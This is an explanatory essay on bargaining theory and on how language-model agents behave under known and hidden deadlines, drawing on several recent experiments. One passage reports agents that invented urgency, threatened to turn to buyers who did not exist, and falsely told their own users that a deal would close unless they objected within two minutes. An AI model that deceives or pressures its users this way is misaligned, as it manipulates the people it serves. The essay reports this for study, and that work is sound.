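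Suppose also that after each rejected offer there is a 10% chance that the talks break down and both get nothing. In the next-to-last round, a responder who rejects the offer has a 90% chance of making the final offer and getting the full $100, so the proposer has to offer $90 and keeps $10. One round earlier, a responder who rejects can expect only 90% of that $10, so the proposer offers $9 and keeps $91.

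| Rounds left, counting the present one | Proposer's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 11 | 69% |
| 12 | 38% |
| No last round | 53% |

When the last round is known, the first proposer's share depends heavily on who will make the final offer. Without a known last round, every proposer is in the same position. If a proposer can get a share *x*, the responder can expect 0.9*x* by refusing and making the next offer, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*. This gives *x* = 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

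The result is a special case of a theorem that the economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the first proposer's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the players' discount factors, the fraction of its value that each player's payoff keeps from one round to the next. Rubinstein's players dislike delay, whereas the players here fear a breakdown. Both motives affect the calculation in the same way because the chance of another round multiplies the discount factor, as in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026). If the chance of breakdown rises from 10% to 50%, the first proposer's share rises from 53% to 67%, and at 100% the first proposer gets everything.

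In this theory, the ending rule only affects how the players split the $100. Both can work out the calculation, so they agree on the first offer whether or not there is a known last round, and none of the money is lost. Unravelling in the dilemma, by contrast, leaves both players worse off. Real negotiations fail because the parties don't know each other's limits and people often turn down a lopsided offer even when refusing costs them money.

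### When only one side knows the deadline

An ultimatum works only if the responder believes it is final. A responder who thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the talks will continue expects about $47 from refusing, so it rejects anything less. If only the proposer knows that time has run out, it must offer about $47 or lose the deal, whereas it could keep almost everything if both knew. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent benefits from being the only one to recognise the last round, because its partner is more likely to still be cooperating.

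People seem to misjudge the effect of revealing a deadline in a negotiation. In experiments published in 2004, the psychologist Don Moore found that negotiators expected to do worse if they revealed their own deadline, but tended to do better. A deadline stops the talks for both sides, and a partner who doesn't know about it has no reason to hurry.

Negotiators who share a known deadline often wait until it is near to agree. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker documented this "deadline effect" in 1988. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) summarises the human research as finding that concessions increase and agreements cluster near deadlines.

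An ultimatum works only if the other side believes it, so a negotiator may also gain by inventing a deadline. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked for such claims in 11,200 negotiations between copies of eight recent language models. When the agents worked from written instructions alone, 0.2% of them pressed the other side with unsupported claims of urgency, such as a threat to turn to buyers who didn't exist. The rate was 0.9% when agents had a simulated user to consult. Agents put unfounded pressure on their own users more often, in 2.5% of negotiations. One told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

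Agents rarely invented urgency, and doing so had practically no correlation with what they earned. Pan and colleagues count these claims over whole negotiations, so we can't tell from the rates whether agents invent more urgency near the end.

### Final offers in a known last round

The clearest case of an agent exploiting a known deadline comes from a program with hand-written rules. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of two-player economic games for language models, including one where a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price. Delay doesn't reduce the payoffs in that game, so the only pressure comes from the round limit and the option to walk away (*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, 2026).

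Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, describe a program they entered in a competition based on these games. When it knew the round limit and the opponent's valuation of the product, it often held out until the next-to-last round. It then made a counter-offer within 0.5% of that valuation, which left the opponent with almost no gain and no time to bargain further. Opponents accepted 670 of 738 such offers (91%), and the program's median share of the gains from trade was 99%.

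Most opponents therefore behaved much as the theory of the last round predicts. They were a mixture of people, language-model agents and programs run by the organisers, and Srivastava and Aqlan don't report separately how often each kind accepted. The result shows that an agent can gain a great deal from a known limit if it knows how to use it, but not whether language models would find the same tactic themselves or how often they give in when an opponent uses it.

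The program could not time this offer when the limit was hidden. In a related game about dividing a sum of money, it handled a hidden limit by assuming each round had a 3% chance of being the last. The exact figure hardly mattered, since the program's average result fell by only about a quarter of a percentile point when Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 3,000 games with an assumed risk of zero.

The same program also defects late in a third game, which is closer to the repeated dilemma. A seller recommends products to a buyer for 20 rounds, knowing which ones are good, and the buyer can stop trusting a seller that lies. Under some payoffs, the program mostly recommends honestly at first, then lies once too few rounds remain for the buyer to punish it. Shapira and colleagues fixed this game at 20 rounds in their experiments, so their data include no version with a hidden end.

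### Known and hidden limits with language models

Shapira and colleagues did vary the limit in the other two games, using thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025. In some price negotiations, the models knew they had ten rounds, while in others the limit was hidden and much longer. An outcome was efficient if it was a sale that benefited both sides, or no sale when no such sale was possible. The table gives the efficiency of each version in percentage points above a one-round game with private valuations and no messages. Each estimate has a margin of error of 1.7 points.

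| Version of the price negotiation | Known limit of ten rounds | Hidden, much longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Valuations public, no messages | 16.7 | 17.4 |
| Valuations public, messages allowed | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| Valuations private, no messages | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Valuations private, messages allowed | 8.3 | 4.1 |

When the models knew each other's valuations, the limit made little difference. When they didn't, efficiency was about 4 points lower with the hidden limit. Shapira and colleagues conclude that longer interaction consistently improved efficiency, but these two rows show the opposite. One plausible reason is that negotiators who can't see each other's valuations learn about them from concessions, and neither side has much reason to concede when there is no visible deadline and no penalty for delay.

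In the game about dividing money, where delay usually shrinks the payoffs, hiding the limit raised efficiency by 3 to 4 points over a known limit of twelve rounds but barely changed the fairness of the division. Hiding the limit should make divisions more equal if final ultimatums are common when it is known, but these games averaged fewer than three recorded decisions each, so most ended long before anyone could make a last offer.

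Neither comparison isolates the effect of hiding the deadline, because the hidden limit was also far longer. It was 99 rounds in the money game, according to Srivastava and Aqlan. A hidden limit of ten or twelve rounds would make the test much more informative.

### Language models against the clock

A deadline in minutes is harder to follow than one in rounds. Sehgal and colleagues had pairs of language models negotiate a hiring contract with seven terms, including salary, holidays and start date. One agent played the manager and the other the candidate. Each had a private table of points and an outside option worth 4,500 points. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree.

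The clock counted the time a model took to respond, plus speaking time at 150 words a minute, so a typical 93-word message took 37 seconds to speak. The prompts gave this speaking rate and the total time at the start. In one condition, the agents were told nothing more about time. In the other, each incoming message began with the number of seconds left. The table shows the share of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiations that ended in a deal, with 100 negotiations per cell.

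| Time limit | Limit stated once | Remaining time at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

Across all three limits, the updates raised the deal rate from 4% to 32%. The final offers in the missed deals were worth about 19,500 points to the pair, compared with 9,000 if both had taken their outside options.

The same model almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. With limits of five to nine turns, 98% to 100% of negotiations succeeded, and in each of the five failures one agent had deliberately taken its outside option. A shortage of turns can't explain the failures under a time limit, since those negotiations averaged 6.7 messages. An agent can count the turns in the conversation, but to track time it has to estimate how long each message took.

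The updates hardly changed what the agents offered, but they made the agents more likely to accept an offer. With the time limit and the value of the offer held constant, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times higher with updates. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient doubled the odds, so a visible countdown raised them about as much as adding 2,650 points to the offer. An agent that can see the time remaining may therefore also be easier to exploit with a poor late offer, though Sehgal and colleagues didn't test this.

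The pattern did not depend on the speaking time. Without it, and with shorter limits, updates raised the deal rate from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds, and the rate reached 100% with or without updates once the agents had two minutes or more. In a second, harder hiring scenario, updates raised the rate from zero to between 3% and 5% at the longer limits, which is too close to zero to support a strong conclusion.

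### Reminders, urgency and keeping time

The agents may have lost track of a deadline mentioned only once, at the start. To check this, Sehgal and colleagues repeated the total time at every turn without saying how much was left. In a separate test, they told the agents to estimate the elapsed time before each move from the number of words exchanged. They ran new baseline negotiations alongside each test because the behaviour of GPT-5.1-chat-latest had changed somewhat since the first experiment. The table gives deal rates averaged over the three limits.

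| Test and model | Limit stated once | With the added instruction or reminder | Remaining time at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| Reminder, GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Reminder, GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Estimating time, GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| Estimating time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| Estimating time, GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

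The reminder had a much smaller effect than the countdown. The effect of the instruction to estimate time ranged from a large gain for GPT-5.1-chat-latest to a small loss for GPT-5-mini. Speaking time alone doesn't explain that loss. When Sehgal and colleagues stopped counting speech against the time limit, GPT-5-mini reached deals in 21% to 60% of negotiations with the instruction and in at least 95% without it.

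GPT-5.1-chat-latest had all the information it needed to estimate the time, but seems to have made little use of it until the prompt told it to. Removing a countdown therefore does not necessarily hide the time from a model. A model that ignores the time in one test may track it closely when the instructions change.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with a reminder that gave no exact time than with the countdown. The reminder, placed at the start of every turn, was that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. Some of the countdown's effect may also come from pressure to settle, so hiding a deadline would require keeping such language out of the prompt too.

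The ten model configurations in the main experiment differed greatly.

| Model | Limit stated once | Remaining time at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
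| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning | 0% | 3.0% |

Only five of the ten comparisons, including the one for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen spent so much time thinking that they sent only about two messages per negotiation. Claude rarely reached a deal in any condition, so its results may reflect how it negotiates more than how it tracks time.

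The agents in both conditions knew the total time, so this experiment does not test a hidden deadline. It also measures agreement rather than exploitation. Sehgal and colleagues report what the offers were worth to the pair, but not whether the agent that made the last offer got a larger share.

In negotiations with a turn limit, the limit determines which agent makes the last offer that the other can still accept. With a limit of six turns, the opening agent makes it, in turn five. With a limit of seven, the other agent makes it, in turn six. If the opening agent earned more under even limits than under odd ones, the agents would be using the last offer to their advantage.

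### Deadlines in simulated and trained negotiators

When two language models negotiate, the deadline affects both of them, which makes it hard to tell whose behaviour caused the result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, in which a language model negotiates a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The experimenters know exactly how the simulated party decides, but the model has to infer that party's limits from its offers and messages.

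The simulated party has a private level of urgency between 0 and 1, and one set of games tests how well models adapt to differences in it. The party may also walk away once the negotiation is halfway to the round limit, and this risk rises towards the end, so it is dangerous to wait until the last round to make an ultimatum. If, for example, the party walked away with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% in rounds six to nine of a ten-round negotiation, it would still be there in round ten only 58% of the time. In round five, the prospect of a final offer worth $99 would then be worth about $58, less than a sure $60.

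Both sides in TERMS-Bench know the termination rules, but an experimenter could easily hide the round limit from the language model and leave the simulated party unchanged. Any difference in the results would then come from the model. The experiment would not show whether models withdraw offers at the last moment, because the present rules require each new offer to match the previous one or concede something.

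*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces the use of deadlines in negotiating software to Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), whose formulas calculate the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. In *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022), Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis trained agents by reinforcement learning, with the current time as one of their inputs. They argue that agents should concede more readily near the deadline, because a failed negotiation leaves both sides with nothing or a fixed fallback value.

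The reward for an agent's bids was the value of the deal if the two sides agreed and −1 otherwise. This gives an agent a strong reason to use the clock to avoid missing a deal. An agent trained without the clock would have to concede earlier or accept a greater risk of running out of time.

### What hiding a deadline can gain and cost

Hiding the deadline can protect the party that would otherwise receive the final offer. Suppose that with a known deadline, 99% of negotiations succeed and the final proposer keeps $90 of $100, so the responder averages about $10. Suppose also that with a hidden deadline, the responder gets $47 when they agree, but they agree less often. The responder then benefits from the hidden deadline as long as more than 21% of negotiations succeed. The two parties together average $99 with the known deadline, so any drop in the success rate reduces their combined average.

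An average payoff can't separate these effects. Zhang and colleagues split it into the share of possible deals that an agent closes and the share of the gains it gets from those deals. They also count deals made when no price could benefit both sides, which matters because an agent in a hurry may accept an offer that is worse than no deal. A test of hidden deadlines would need all three measures for both parties.

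The evidence that hiding a deadline harms negotiations is so far somewhat better than the evidence that it helps. Removing the countdown sharply reduced agreements in some models, and a hidden limit was associated with less efficient trade when valuations were private, but neither experiment isolated the effect of hiding a deadline. No study seems to have compared how often language models make late ultimatums, withdraw offers or break promises under known and hidden deadlines of the same length.

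Ending the negotiation at random, with a stated chance of breakdown after each refusal, may be better than saying nothing about the deadline. Neither side can identify the last offer in advance, but both know that any refusal could end the negotiation without a deal. If the chance is 10%, the theory predicts immediate agreement on a nearly even split. Language models may not respond that way, since some of them react to the mention of a random end but only slightly to its probability.

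## Whether the effect holds under other training, wording and late disclosure

An agent that cooperates to the end of a game whose length is hidden may do so only because it doesn't know that the game is ending. The most direct test is to let the agent play without knowing the length, then tell it at the start of the last round that no more rounds will follow. If the agent then defects, it was still disposed to defect in the last round, and hiding the end had only kept it from knowing when to do so.

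### Announcing the last round late

With a language model, an experimenter can get both halves of the comparison from one game by copying the conversation after nine rounds with a hidden end. One copy receives the usual prompt for round ten, and the other receives the same prompt plus "This is the final round." Both copies share the history that the agent's own play produced, so earlier moves can't explain a difference between them. If 50 of 100 agents cooperate in the first copy and defect in the second, while 2 do the reverse, the announcement has lowered cooperation by 48 percentage points.

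Any unexpected sentence might disturb an agent's play, so a third copy should contain a harmless one, such as "Another round will follow this one." That sentence has to be true, so the third copy needs an eleventh round.

The result is easier to interpret when compared with games in which the agent knew the length from the start. These invented cooperation rates for round ten show three possible outcomes.

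| Agent | Hidden throughout | Announced in round ten | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects whenever it recognises the last round | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Defects only if it knew the length all along | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| Cooperates either way | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The middle row has several possible explanations. Nine rounds of cooperation may have given the agent a habit or loyalty that persists after the announcement. Agents in the known-end games may also have started defecting before round ten. Or the agent may have missed the announcement, which a comprehension check would reveal.

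It also matters whether the partner hears the announcement. An agent that thinks its partner has heard it may defect because it expects the partner to defect. If the agent thinks only it knows, it can instead exploit a partner that is still cooperating. To isolate this second case, researchers can pair the agent with a scripted tit-for-tat partner and truthfully tell it that the partner's moves don't depend on the announcement.

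A reinforcement learner trained without a clock has to learn what a last-round signal means through further training. The experimenter has to continue training with the signal and count the episodes until the learner defects in the last round. If this takes much longer than it does for an untrained learner given the same signal, the earlier training left some resistance to defecting. Defecting in the last round against tit-for-tat always earns 2 extra points, so I expect both learners to do it eventually.

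No published study seems to have run the late-disclosure test in full. Teo announced a final round in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, but the prompt already included the game's length.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence by comparing one-round games with games that could continue. It tested six model configurations in four social dilemmas and instructed each to maximise its own points. In one-round games, the recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation, average payoffs rose from 7% to 59% when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The models most often justified their moves by their own payoffs and by equilibrium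 reasoning.

Agents like these would probably defect if they learned that a round was the last, but a history of cooperation, which a one-round game lacks, may affect their choice. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 always defected in a one-round game but always cooperated in the tenth of ten rounds.

### Final and continuing rounds in Coopshift

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing late disclosure in one part of *Coopshift*. They gave models a record of past play, set the current round at 41 and asked for a single decision. They told the models either that the interaction would end after this round or that there was a 99% chance of another.

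The experiment covered seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training: after pretraining on text, after training on demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Every model was given the same 22 histories. One was empty, and the other 21 showed the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one of seven scripted patterns, such as everyone cooperating or only the partners cooperating.

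The seven games are the public goods game and six others. In the shared-resource game, players choose how much to extract. In the donation game, a player pays to benefit two others. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player must bear a cost for everyone, and in the assurance game, contributors get a return only if enough players contribute. In the trust game, an investor relies on two trustees to return money. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, averaged over families and training stages, then the continuing rate minus the final-round rate at each stage. For the traveller's dilemma, the figures are claims on a scale from 0 to 100.

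| Game | Final round | Continuing | Difference, pretrained | Difference, after demonstrations | Difference, after preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Shared resource | 43.9 | 59.0 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Donation | 61.0 | 64.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Assurance | 72.9 | 75.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
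| Traveller's dilemma | 53.2 | 40.7 | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |
| Trust | 73.9 | 75.4 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 |

The continuing prompt made a clear difference in two games. In the shared-resource game, it raised restraint by 15 points on average, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 24 when the seven families are treated as the sample. In the traveller's dilemma, it lowered claims by 13 points. High claims are cooperative in that game, so the prospect of more rounds made play less cooperative, contrary to what the theory of repeated games would suggest.

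The donation game is the closest of the seven to the prisoner's dilemma. Its average difference was 3 points, with an interval of about −6 to 12. In this game, as in the public goods and shared-resource games, defecting in a final round earns more whatever the others do. These small models still cooperated in 61%, 74% and 44% of final-round decisions respectively. (In the volunteer's dilemma and the assurance game, a self-interested player can have good reason to cooperate in a last round, so their high rates are less surprising.)

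The averages may understate the effect on agents that have been cooperating with each other. Only six of the 22 histories end in mutual cooperation. If the final-round prompt lowered cooperation by 50 points after those six and changed nothing after the others, the average drop would be about 14 points. A test of late disclosure requires separate results for those six histories.

### Three changes in one prompt

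The continuing prompt in Coopshift includes a 99% chance of another round, a statement that the model's actions will be visible, and a long-run goal, so the differences combine the effects of all three.

Making behaviour public or changing the agents' goals could each matter a good deal. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), cooperation in groups of language models declined over the first ten rounds, and making each agent's behaviour public was enough to cancel the decline. Pal and colleagues found that adding a single instruction to maximise points ended first-round cooperation in three of the models they tested.

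This makes the most interesting row of the table, the shared-resource game, hard to interpret. The difference there grew from 6 points to 14 and then 25 as training progressed. Training may have made the models' restraint depend more on there being future rounds. But training also teaches models to follow instructions, so the later versions may simply have responded more to the sentence about long-run points. Giving both prompts the same goal and the same statement about visibility would separate these explanations.

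In a further experiment in Coopshift, Liu and colleagues took records of public goods games that the trained models had played against copies of themselves, and asked for a new decision with the records either shown or hidden. The table gives contribution rates, with those for hidden records calculated from the differences they report.

| Training stage and records | Final round | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
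| After demonstrations, records shown | 36% | 42% |
| After demonstrations, records hidden | 52% | 58% |
| After preferences or rewards, records shown | 35% | 41% |
| After preferences or rewards, records hidden | 47% | 63% |

The final-round prompt lowered contributions by 6 to 17 points in every row, but in the scripted public goods test it had slightly raised them for the most trained models. The two tests used different payoffs and histories, and results varied widely between families, so neither result reliably indicates the typical size of the effect.

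Showing the records lowered contributions by 16 and 12 points even in the final round, when partners' past behaviour no longer affects which move earns more. The models seem to respond to how others have treated them whether or not more rounds will follow, so a late announcement has to be compared with no announcement after the same history.

Training also changes how often models cooperate, and so how far cooperation can fall. In 200-round donation games with forty rounds visible, the pretrained models cooperated in about 54% of moves, the demonstration-trained ones in about 14%, and the most trained in about 10%. One-round tests don't predict such differences well. In the public goods game, the most trained models contributed 9 percentage points more often than the demonstration-trained ones in one-round tests, but 1 point less often in repeated play.

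### Languages and assigned personalities

Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, had pairs of language models play a ten-round dilemma in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin Chinese. Each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. Half the conditions included a sentence giving the total number of rounds, and the other half omitted it. All prompts gave the current round number.

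This experiment does bear on hiding the end, because the game lasted ten rounds whether or not the agents knew the length. Scores were penalties, so lower was better. Proverbio and colleagues report that penalties were generally lower in English and when the length was unknown. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which introduced the software they used, makes a narrower claim about a similar experiment, that penalties were lower in English when the number of rounds was unknown, particularly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is therefore unclear whether hiding the length also lowered penalties in the other four languages.

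The main results are total penalties, which don't show which rounds the benefit came from. Two agents that always cooperate receive a penalty of 2 each per round, or 20 over the game. If both defect only in round ten, they receive 6 each in that round and finish with 24. They would also finish with 24 if they both defected in one middle round and then returned to cooperating. Proverbio and colleagues don't compare round ten under the two conditions, so the lower penalties could reflect more cooperation throughout the game.

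Language could matter more than whether the agents knew when the game would end. Two cooperative Claude agents had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in all four other languages, so testing only in English would have been misleading. GPT-4o and Llama were more consistent across languages. For Llama, the assigned personality also mattered more when the game's length was known. That would fit selfish agents exploiting the known ending, though total penalties can't confirm it.

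### Messages before the last move

*When Numbers Start Talking* tests whether the kind of message agents exchange affects their final move. The agents always knew there were ten rounds, so the results apply only to last-round behaviour when the end is known.

The effects were large and went in opposite directions. When one GPT-4o agent had a cooperative personality and the other a selfish one, they cooperated in 53% of final moves in the dilemma after exchanging messages in words, and 19% in the versions with numbers. Two selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated in 18% of final moves with words and 96% with numbers. Some of the numerical versions contained only random digits, so the agents need not have used the numbers to reach an agreement. Two cooperative GPT-4o agents cooperated in every final round, whatever the messages.

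The payoffs also make this last round unusual. According to the dilemma prompt, only the penalty from the final round would count, although earlier rounds still mattered for strategy. Early cooperation therefore carried no penalty, and an agent's whole score depended on one move. This gives a selfish agent even more reason than usual to defect at the end, which makes DeepSeek's 96% more striking. These rates therefore can't be used to estimate last-round cooperation in an ordinary repeated game.

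In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), groups of three agents played for ten rounds. Personality didn't prevent cooperation from collapsing in the final rounds, and the agents mostly settled on the same non-cooperative choices. With cooperative personalities, some agents kept contributing late in the game while others defected. This is again evidence about how agents play near the end of a game, and it doesn't show whether hiding the end from them changes their play.

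### Training on one kind of ending and testing on another

To find out whether a hidden end changes a model's disposition to defect, an experimenter could train some language models in games of known, fixed length and others in games of random length, then test both groups on both kinds of game. No one seems to have published this comparison, although several studies include parts of it.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) compares ways of giving models a memory. It includes one dilemma with a known length of five rounds and another with a random length of three to six, and the two versions show how this kind of test can mislead. Suppose a model trained on the five-round game has learned to cooperate four times and then defect. It now plays against a tit-for-tat opponent in games of three, four, five or six rounds, each equally likely.

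Half of these games end before round five, so the model cooperates throughout. A quarter end in round five, when it exploits its partner. In the remaining quarter, it defects in round five and the partner retaliates in round six. The model therefore exploits its partner in the last round of one game in four instead of every game, even though its policy hasn't changed. Announcing the last round in the shorter games would show whether it can also defect before round five.

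If a model trained on random lengths cooperates in the last round of a game with a stated length, training may have given it a lasting tendency to cooperate. Or it may have learned to ignore sentences about length because they never helped it during training. A comprehension check can partly distinguish these explanations. Training the model further with a known length would show how long it keeps cooperating once defection earns a reward.

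The results on transfer so far cover only changes in game length. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes language-model agents trained to steer how their partners learn. These agents exploited their partners about equally well in games of 20, 50 and 100 rounds. However, all the games had a fixed length, and the final move would barely change an average score. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one successful last-round defection raises the average over 100 rounds by 0.02 points.

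Training can also remove the cooperation that hiding the end is meant to protect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), standard multi-agent reinforcement learning drove open models towards greedy play in the repeated dilemma and two related games. The paper proposes using Advantage Alignment instead, which also takes into account how the partner's rewards compare with what the partner could expect. Models that learn to cooperate this way would be better subjects for a transfer test, since they would start out cooperating and the test could show whether they stop.

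Practice on other games, without further training, may not prevent last-round defection either. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) compares agents that first played a series of other games with agents that went straight to the main one. Cooperation commonly collapsed in the final round in every condition. One agent, based on a Qwen model, explained that "there are no more opportunities for future cooperation or punishment". An agent that reasons this way would be a good one to test with late disclosure, because its explanation would still apply if it had only just learned when the game would end.

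### Judging a claimed effect

Five questions are useful when someone claims that hiding the end prevents last-round defection.

- Which models did the experimenters test, and how much did cooperation fall when those same versions knew the end? Successive releases from one developer can differ sharply here, as Affonso found in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.
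- Which payoffs did they use? In the dilemma that Proverbio and colleagues used, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/3, compared with 1/2 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In Tewolde and colleagues' dilemma the threshold is also 1/2, so it isn't surprising that changing δ from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to cooperation. Defection can also be a matter of degree. In a market game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, where the cooperative output was 3.75 units, an agent produced 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in the last round.
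- Who was the partner? When Tewolde and colleagues gave models a new partner every round, along with information about that partner's past, average payoffs reached only 23% to 32% of the way to full cooperation, instead of 59% with the same partner throughout.
- What exactly did the agents read, and does the effect survive rewording? The corrected description in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* shows why the code is worth checking. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) offers a model for the rewording. It keeps the payoffs fixed and varies how the prompt presents the agent's persona, the rules and the record of past play. With many versions, the analysis has to correct for the number of comparisons, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* does.
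- Did the experimenters announce the last round to agents that had been cooperating without knowing it? If they didn't, the result leaves open what those agents would do if they found out.
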